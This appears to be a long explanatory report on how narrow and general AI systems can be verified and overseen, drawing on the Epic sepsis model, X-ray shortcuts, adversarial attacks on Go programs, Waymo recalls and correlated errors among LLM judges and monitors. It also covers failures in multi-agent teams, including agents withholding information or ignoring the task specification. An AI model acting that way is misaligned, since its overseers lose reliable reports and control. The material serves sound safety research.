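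Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared its scores with what happened in nearly 40,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. They measured the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (guessing would give 0.5). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to evaluate eight people to find one case. The study appeared in 2021, about three years after the model's release.

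Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Although the task was narrow, Epic had specified it wrongly, so its model predicted when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which is less useful to them than a warning before they do.

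The formula was simple, although Narayanan and Kapoor blamed complex models for failures like this. Anyone allowed to read the formula could have noticed that antibiotics were among its inputs, but Epic kept it proprietary, so its simplicity didn't help outsiders.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the Epic model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. This counts against Relins and Birks's argument that findings about a narrow tool in one place carry over to others because the task is the same. The hospitals using the Epic model had the same task but different patients and records.

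Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new model is more complex than the first, yet it did better at every site and on every measure. To compare sites fairly, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

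| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 developed sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people. So only 25 of the 188 flagged patients, or 13%, had sepsis.

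A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The figures also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, in which patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises ignoring scores that early.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found the fault, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

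### X-rays and hospital markings

A model can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. The network trained on data from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

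Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could improve its score by recognizing where an image came from. Ranking images only by hospital scored 0.861. When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

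Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut inflated the network's score on images from those two hospitals to 0.899 and lowered its score on the Indiana images to 0.641.

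Training a separate model for each hospital might not solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

These were research models, so the experiment doesn't show that any patient was harmed. But the problem has appeared with more than one disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models trained to detect COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems.

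### Equal test scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives a general explanation. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on data from other sources, and the developer can't tell from the test which one they have.

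Suppose x₁ measures a sign of disease and x₂ measures a marking left by the scanner, and the two are equal in every training image. A model could then learn any prediction of the form

w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂.

When x₁ and x₂ are equal, the prediction is x₁ for any value of w, so all these models get the same test score. At a hospital whose scanner leaves no marking, x₂ is 0 and the prediction becomes w·x₁. A model with w = 1 still works, while one with w = 0 never detects the disease. The training data doesn't favor either model, so chance may determine which one training produces.

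The paper demonstrates this with ten models that examine photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random seed used in training, but their performance varied on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital should therefore use images from its own cameras to test the exact model it plans to install.

*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows when a simpler model is the safer choice. Suppose the best prediction at one hospital is a linear formula plus a more complicated pattern g. At a second hospital, the linear part is the same but the pattern has shrunk to c times g. A flexible model that learned g at the first hospital has an extra average squared error of (1 − c)² times the average of g² at the second. A linear model that ignored g has an extra error of c² times the same average,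 so it does better whenever c is below one half. If c is 0.4, for example, the multipliers are 0.36 for the flexible model and 0.16 for the linear one.

If the complicated pattern also holds at the second hospital, the flexible model is better. Lin and colleagues also stress that parameter count alone doesn't determine which model is better, and that a linear model isn't protected when the linear part changes. Epic's first model seems to be an example, since it was a weighted formula that relied partly on antibiotic orders.

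### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go should be much easier to verify. The rules are exact, a computer can determine who won, and the game is the same wherever it is played. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016.

Six years later, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described a search for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by training a second program solely to beat it. The attacker eventually learned to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surround KataGo's ring of stones in turn. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't recognize the danger until too late. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won more than 97% of games. One of the researchers learned to play the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs with it.

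Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, using 8% as much computation as the defense, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker learned an unrelated strategy that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

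They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games. Letting the defender search further ahead made it harder to beat but did not make it safe. They also built a Go program around a transformer, a different kind of network, and it had the same weakness.

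Human amateurs can easily learn to defend against these attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs can't because they learn by playing against copies of themselves, which rarely play such strange moves. A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements of stones. Self-play covers a tiny fraction of them. Go's exact rules made the weakness easy to measure once someone looked for it, but they didn't prevent it or make it easy to fix.

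### Robotaxis

Waymo's driving software also performs a single task, but it controls cars on public streets. The public can read about its faults in filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

In fall 2025, NHTSA investigated a Waymo vehicle that had driven past a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's software had passed about 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA (2025) considered earlier similar incidents very likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software released on August 20, which in some circumstances made a car that had stopped for a bus set off again too early. Waymo's monitoring found an incident from September 22, and the company had replaced the software by November 5. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about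 22 million miles in the 11 weeks between the two releases.

Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on December 10, according to the NTSB, the agency that investigates transportation accidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* says violations continued after software updates, including one on December 1. The people watching the buses had evidence about the repair that was missing from the company's account.

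Waymo responded to flooding by restricting where and when its cars drive. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40-mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, which NHTSA (2026) described as an interim remedy while a permanent one was still in development. Restricting the operating domain (the conditions in which a system may run) is a quick way to contain a fault before a permanent fix is ready.

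In June 2026, Waymo reported that 3,871 vehicles could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software sometimes failed to recognize the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo began installing a fix on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25.

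A similar problem was back by November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final fix and kept its cars off freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred them from the state's freeways a few days before the recall, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record). Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company issued a second recall the same day as the first because its cars sometimes didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

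A collision-avoidance network receives five numbers, so engineers can state its safety rules for every combination of them. They can't do the same for a self-driving car, because nobody can list everything it might meet on a freeway. But Waymo owns its entire fleet and can update or restrict every car at once, whereas Epic's customers decide when to replace an old model, and many hadn't done so after four years.

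### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a success for narrow AI, although nobody can read its reasoning from its weights. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths.

Forecasters have good reason to trust this record because they can soon check each forecast against what the storm did. They can score a five-day forecast made on Monday on Saturday, using a storm position that everyone accepts.

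Sepsis predictions are much harder to score because doctors disagree about when sepsis begins, and an alert may change the treatment and therefore the outcome. The hurricane model also has little authority, since people issue the official forecast and can compare the model with others before relying on it. A good average score over past storms can still hide a weakness in rare ones, such as storms that strengthen unusually fast, because a season contains few of them.

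### The missing comparison

None of these cases shows whether a general model would have been easier to oversee. The sepsis studies compared two specialized models with each other and with clinicians, and the robotaxi filings cover a single company's software. A fair comparison would give a specialized model and a general one the same patients and the same number of alerts, then record how many errors each made and how long staff took to notice them.

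The number of known faults is also a poor guide to how many exist. Vehicle makers must report safety defects to a regulator, and hospitals keep records that let researchers check a prediction years later. An office that uses a chatbot to summarize documents may keep no record of what the summaries left out. Specialized systems could therefore have a worse public record partly because their mistakes are easier to find.

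### Monitoring by task and by capability

Hospitals traditionally monitor a clinical model by tracking how well it does its task. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this suits models trained for a single task. Such a model's accuracy will fall as patients and medical practice change from those in its training data, so the hospital knows what to watch for. A language model wasn't trained for the hospital's task or patients, so its training provides no such baseline. A hospital may also use it for more tasks than anyone could monitor separately.

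One proposal is to monitor capabilities, such as summarizing or translating, across all the tasks that use them. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarize hospital stays, write up appointments and prepare instructions for patients going home. Each task has too few omissions to cause concern, but together they show that the model leaves things out when its input is too long.

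Pooling omissions across tasks makes an unusual increase easier to detect. Suppose each of three tasks normally produces two omissions a month, and this month each produces five. If omissions occur independently, a single task would have five or more by chance in about 5% of months. The three tasks together would have 15 or more, instead of the usual six, by chance in about 0.1% of months.

Kellogg and colleagues present this as a framework and don't report a trial of it. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities, that people can't check every measure by hand, and that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They propose using other language models for much of the routine checking, but those models need checking too.

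Monitoring by task also has a weakness, because it depends on defining success correctly. A hospital that monitored Epic's first model using Epic's definition of sepsis might have concluded that the model worked well.

### Aviation rules and the law

Aviation regulators pay close attention to how much authority a system has. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person and systems that work alongside one, and leaves more independent automation for later. The agency expects developers to define the operating domain and show that their data represents it, and small size alone doesn't qualify a network for lighter treatment. The agency also assumes that the model stops learning before approval, so the aircraft carries the version the regulator assessed.

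The EU's AI Act also treats breadth and risk separately. It classifies AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing as high-risk, but exempts a system that performs only a "narrow procedural task," such as sorting incoming documents into categories, if it poses no significant risk. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to manage its risks, use good data and arrange for human oversight, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties.

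This exception depends more on the system's role in a decision than on how many tasks it can do. A program that predicts reoffending has only one task, but it profiles people, and the Act never allows the exception for profiling. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole.

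Relins and Birks recommend that official police guidance always distinguish narrow AI from general-purpose AI, that police prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, and that forces stop using general models in operations until there is enough evidence that they are safe. They also want an independent national body with the authority to produce that evidence. These proposals follow from their argument that building a narrow tool already involves much of the work of checking it.

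The sepsis model supports part of that argument. It produced a score for every patient, so outsiders could calculate its error rate without Epic's help. But development hadn't exposed the fault, and hospitals used the model for years before those results were published.

People don't always challenge narrow output, either. The California committee describes a system that Toronto used in 2022 for one simple task, predicting when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. Officials never overruled it. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. These figures could both be true. For example, if the water is unsafe on 10 days out of 100, a system that misses six of them and closes the beaches unnecessarily on four others is right 90% of the time.

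## How errors and guarantees carry through a chain of models

The specialized systems in hospitals, cars and weather offices mostly do one job each. A company that wants the breadth of a general model could connect many such systems in a chain, so that each system's output becomes the next one's input. It could test each system separately, but it would also need to know what those tests imply about the whole chain.

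### Replacing one general model with many specialists

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this idea at book length as "comprehensive AI services." Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, and some services coordinate others or develop new ones. Together they could do whatever people want from a general agent, without a single system that pursues its own goals. A service can have broad knowledge even though its task is narrow. Drexler thinks a translation service would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, and that optimizing it for translation would keep its computation directed at that task.

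His case for safety relies on the boundaries between services. Developers can test a component by itself, reuse it once it has a good record, limit what information it receives and keeps, and have competing services criticize its work. None of this requires them to understand how the component works internally.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) makes a mainly economic case for small models. It argues that AI agents, which use language models and software tools to carry out tasks, mostly use the models for repetitive jobs such as filling in a template. A model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters could take over many of these jobs after fine-tuning on 10,000 to 100,000 logged examples. Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

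The paper estimates that small models could reliably handle 60% of the requests in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These are judgments about each agent's design, and the paper doesn't report testing the replacements. Every request also counts equally in these percentages, regardless of its importance. The requests left for a large model include planning and recovering from unexpected errors, where one mistake can affect everything that follows. The small models would be fine-tuned language models, so they would probably keep abilities the job doesn't need.

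Many small models already work alongside a general model instead of replacing it. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) lists screening prompts, choosing tools and drafting text among their uses. In drafting, the small model proposes the next few tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. The large model rejects bad guesses, so they waste time but don't reach the user. This arrangement saves time and money, but supervisors still have to oversee a general model.

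Splitting the work among several models gives auditors more to inspect. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of agents that writes a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts revenue and income, a third runs code to analyze trends, and a coordinator writes the summary. An auditor can compare the extracted revenue with the filing before the third agent uses it, whereas a general model that wrote the whole report in one call might leave only its written reasoning to inspect. The operator can also give web access to the first agent only and let the third run code without a network connection. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that an operator can keep several different versions of a module, so that the system still runs if one of them fails.

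### How errors add up

Suppose each step in a chain is right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps fail independently, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability 0.99^n. That is 90.4% for 10 steps and 60.5% for 50.

If we add a checker that catches 80% of the errors at each step, and someone corrects every error it catches, each step fails 0.2% of the time. All 50 steps then succeed with probability 0.998^50, or about 90.5%.

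Multiplying these probabilities assumes independence. There is also a bound that holds however the failures are related:

P(at least one step fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that step i fails. Fifty steps that each fail 1% of the time therefore fail at most 50% of the time as a chain.

| Steps | Success if failures are independent | Guaranteed success without independence | With the checker, if independent | With the checker, guaranteed |
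|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% | 98.0% | 98% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 50% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% | 81.9% | 80% |

The guaranteed figures in the last column still depend on the checker catching 80% of the errors that each step makes in this chain, but they hold whether or not different steps fail together.

A chain is more reliable when its steps fail together than when they fail independently. If 1% of documents are illegible scans, and all 50 steps fail on exactly those documents, the chain succeeds on the other 99%. But a checker is much less useful if it fails on the same inputs as the step it checks. If it missed every error, the 50-step chain would succeed 60.5% of the time, the same as with no checker.

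Without a checker to catch errors, each step in a chain must be more reliable than the chain as a whole. For 50 independent steps to all succeed 99% of the time, each can fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that a step meets that standard, a tester would need to run it about 15,000 times without a failure. The trials would also have to use the kind of input the step receives in the chain, because a model that does well on clean documents may do worse on another model's summaries.

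Checking also creates work. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would raise two or three false alarms in a typical 50-step run, and someone would have to deal with them.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Operators often use one language model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how the result depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, the share that both accept is

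p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where r is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' answers, they would both accept 2.1%. The most they could share is 5%, in which case the more accurate model's errors would all go unnoticed.

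Language models share far more errors than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make two correct models appear to share an error.

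More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. This is a problem for Drexler's proposal, which depends on diverse services that can check one another independently. Replacing each specialist with a better one could reduce total errors but make the remaining ones harder for another model to catch.

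Adding more checkers helps less than operators might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more similar judges would never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But he got a similar result when the judges chose the better of two responses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*,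 Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found somewhat less overlap in a panel of ten judges, which was worth about 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was greater among frontier models.

Taking a vote among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

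Operators can try to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different families or using specialized checkers. Gorbett and colleagues tested the first approach with detectors that read models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true, and found that accuracy mattered more than family. With one type of detector, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

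There is less evidence on specialized checkers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with two specialized models for judging work against a rubric. The general and specialized models made correlated errors, and the general models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors. Two specialized models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a checker built for a single task can still make errors that correlate with those of general models.

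Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these contradictions gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

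A check that works differently is more likely to fail independently. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guarding AI components with simpler systems, ideally ending in conventional software that engineers can verify. In the financial chain, a short program could confirm that the quarterly revenues add up to the annual figure. It wouldn't detect that an agent had retrieved the wrong company's filing, but its errors also wouldn't come from misreading the text, as a language model's might.

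### Contracts between components

Even if every component in a chain has a proof, the proofs may not combine. Engineers can describe each component with a contract, which pairs an assumption about its inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. If component A feeds component B, B's guarantee applies only when A's output satisfies B's assumption. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that modern programming languages can check some contracts for ordinary software before it runs.

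Suppose a delivery company measures road distances in units of 100 meters. The first component of its system is a shortest-path network like the one in *Spec2Weights*, which is exact for distances up to 4,096 but gives wrong answers without warning beyond that. The second component predicts delivery times, and its developers have proved that for distances up to 3,000 units, the predictions are within ten minutes of the company's formula for driving time.

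For a route of 3,500 units, the first network correctly returns 3,500, but the time model has no guarantee at that distance, so its prediction could be badly wrong. A simple limit on the time model's input would catch this case.

The developers could extend the second proof to 5,000 units, but that would leave a less visible problem. Suppose a route is 5,000 units long, or 500 kilometers, and the first network wrongly returns 4,096, which is within the time model's permitted range. At 80 kilometers an hour, the model predicts a trip of about 5 hours and 7 minutes, but the real trip takes 6 hours and 15 minutes. The prediction is right for the distance the model received, so the contract between the two components has to require that the distance be correct as well as within range. Nobody can confirm that the distance is correct from the number alone.

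The company can solve this by checking the road map before the first network runs. A shortest route never visits the same town twice, so on a map of 50 towns it uses at most 49 roads. If the towns are all connected and no road is longer than 80 units, no shortest route is longer than 49 × 80 = 3,920 units. On any such map, the first network is exact, its output is within the time model's range, and the ten-minute guarantee covers the whole chain.

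Most learned components are only approximately right, so their contracts also have to limit how errors grow. If A's output can be off by e_A, B adds an error of up to e_B, and B's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, then

total error ≤ L × e_A + e_B.

When L is 2, B can double any error it receives. Ten such components in a row could turn an error of 1 unit into an error of 1,024 units, even if none added an error of its own. A chain of accurate components can therefore have a very weak guarantee.

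Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about a system's surroundings among the most difficult and error-prone parts of engineering. One of their examples of a system failure is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost shortly after its first launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and had worked within the limits of that rocket's flights, but it couldn't store a value related to Ariane 5's greater horizontal speed.

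Modular designs can also be harder to prove correct with current verification tools. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the verification competition, comes from learned database indexes, which use neural networks to predict where a record is stored. The original design is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network makes the final prediction. Kaulen and colleagues report that verifying this switch between networks was "inconvenient/unsupported", so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree.

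The switch is hard to verify because two neighboring inputs can go to different networks, which may make the output jump. To verify the tree, a tool would have to determine which inputs reach each small network, then check each network on those inputs. This is possible in principle, but it was easier to give the tools one large network. A proof about that network doesn't apply to the tree. An AI agent that decides which specialist to call contains a similar switch, and its input is often free text, which makes the possible routes much harder to list.

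### Safe parts and unsafe systems

Contracts can only rule out problems that someone has thought to specify. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many serious accidents to unexpected interactions among components that each met their requirements, sometimes made worse by a faulty part. They cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the banking collapse of 2008 as examples. Engineers often miss such interactions because they define the system too narrowly, leaving out the people and organizations around it.

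Feedback can cause this kind of failure even when the parts are very simple. Suppose one bookseller's program always sets its price 0.2% below a competitor's, while the competitor's program sets its price 27% above the first seller's. Each rule makes sense by itself, and either program would pass a test against a fixed price. But together they multiply the prices by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.27, every round, so a $20 book costs about $214 after ten rounds.

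It can also be unclear which component is responsible for an error. In the financial chain, the first agent might retrieve last year's filing because nobody specified the year. The second could then extract the figures correctly, the third calculate the right trend, and the coordinator summarize the result accurately. The report would still be out of date, although every agent had followed its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" and warn that it makes accountability hard to trace in large systems. The measured failure rates of multi-agent systems include such misunderstandings between agents, but calculations based on separate steps do not.

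A chain can also have abilities that none of its parts has. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favor specialization, point out that any computation can in principle be built from very simple operations. Drexler's proposal depends on this, since he wants narrow services to provide general capability when combined. He acknowledges that some combinations could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, but thinks preventing this is easier than controlling a general agent that modifies itself.

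Tomašev and colleagues are more worried about it. They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. Specialized agents are cheaper for many tasks, and standard communication protocols help agents find and use one another's skills. A better coordinator could suddenly make an existing network much more capable. Developers who test agents one at a time might not notice, because no individual agent would have changed. People could also do narrow jobs in the patchwork, for a system that sets the goals.

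*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) accepts this argument and points out that verifying each agent does not by itself ensure the safety of the system they form. It adds that society would need ways to govern interactions among agents even if general intelligence first appeared in a single model.

One objection is that the coordinator may already be general. In the financial example, it has to divide an open-ended request into tasks, choose an agent for each and combine the results. If only a general model can do that well, the specialists are just its tools. Tomašev and colleagues reply that agents might also borrow or buy skills from one another without a central coordinator.

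Another objection is that a single model may reach general intelligence before a patchwork of models does. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites work estimating that the longest software tasks most models can complete take less than three hours. But METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). This weakens the case that a patchwork will come first, but capable agents can still combine into groups. *AGIs as collectives* describes groups whose members are each generally intelligent and can exchange roles. An overseer who checked that each member had a narrow job would learn little about what such a group could do.

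Tomašev and colleagues propose testing whether groups of agents can complete tasks that no member can complete alone, and watching for clusters of agents that start working together regularly. They would keep agents in a controlled market, separated from the open internet and real financial systems, and require human approval before an output takes effect. Their plan combines market rules, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and regulation, which they expect to be robust together if the failures of these defenses are largely uncorrelated. Monitoring by language models is unlikely to meet that condition when the agents are also language models, whereas blocking an agent's internet access doesn't depend on another model detecting its mistakes.

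## Experiments and incidents with systems of many models

Researchers have mostly studied chains of models by building teams of language-model agents. These agents are seldom narrow models. Developers usually run several copies of one general model and give each a narrow role, such as planner, programmer or tester, but every copy keeps the abilities its role doesn't need. Experiments on such teams are therefore good evidence about dividing work into narrow roles, but weaker evidence about narrow models.

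### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. A trace is the record of what the agents wrote and did during one task. Experts first read 150 traces closely and identified 14 types of failure. Their agreement on the labels scored 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labeled the full collection.

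System design problems made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% were misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's input, withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The remaining 23.5% involved poor checking of the result or stopping at the wrong time. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives similar shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for an earlier version of the study, which had about 200 traces.

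A failure labeled "system design" may not have been caused by the design. For example, the category includes agents that disobey the task specification, which a better model might obey. Experiments that changed a team's design but kept the same model are stronger evidence of the design's effect. These changes raised success by up to 15.6 percentage points.

Later work examines the handoffs more closely. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme with four kinds of handoff error: missing data, references that change meaning, corrupted content, and requests that the receiving agent can't carry out. In a case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a chain of agents gave a confident probability estimate because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Other problems appear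 when agents belong to different owners and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists one in which a team never discovers that another agent has the skill it needs.

An error can also spread from agent to agent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked how many agents adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the number rose step by step as the agents passed the error along. An agent that receives the error from several others is more likely to adopt it. For example, if an agent had a 30% chance of adopting the error from each sender, and these chances were independent, three senders would raise the probability to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

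### Which tasks gain from more agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the problem. A centralized team has a coordinator that assigns the work and combines the results, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some discussion between agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents more rounds of reasoning to make up for the teams' parallel work.

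| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | About 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | About 21% (independent) |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | About 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Using a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
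| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The financial tasks are easy to split among agents. One agent can read company filings while another searches the news and a third examines the business's operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks are harder to split. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between them used up much of the budget.

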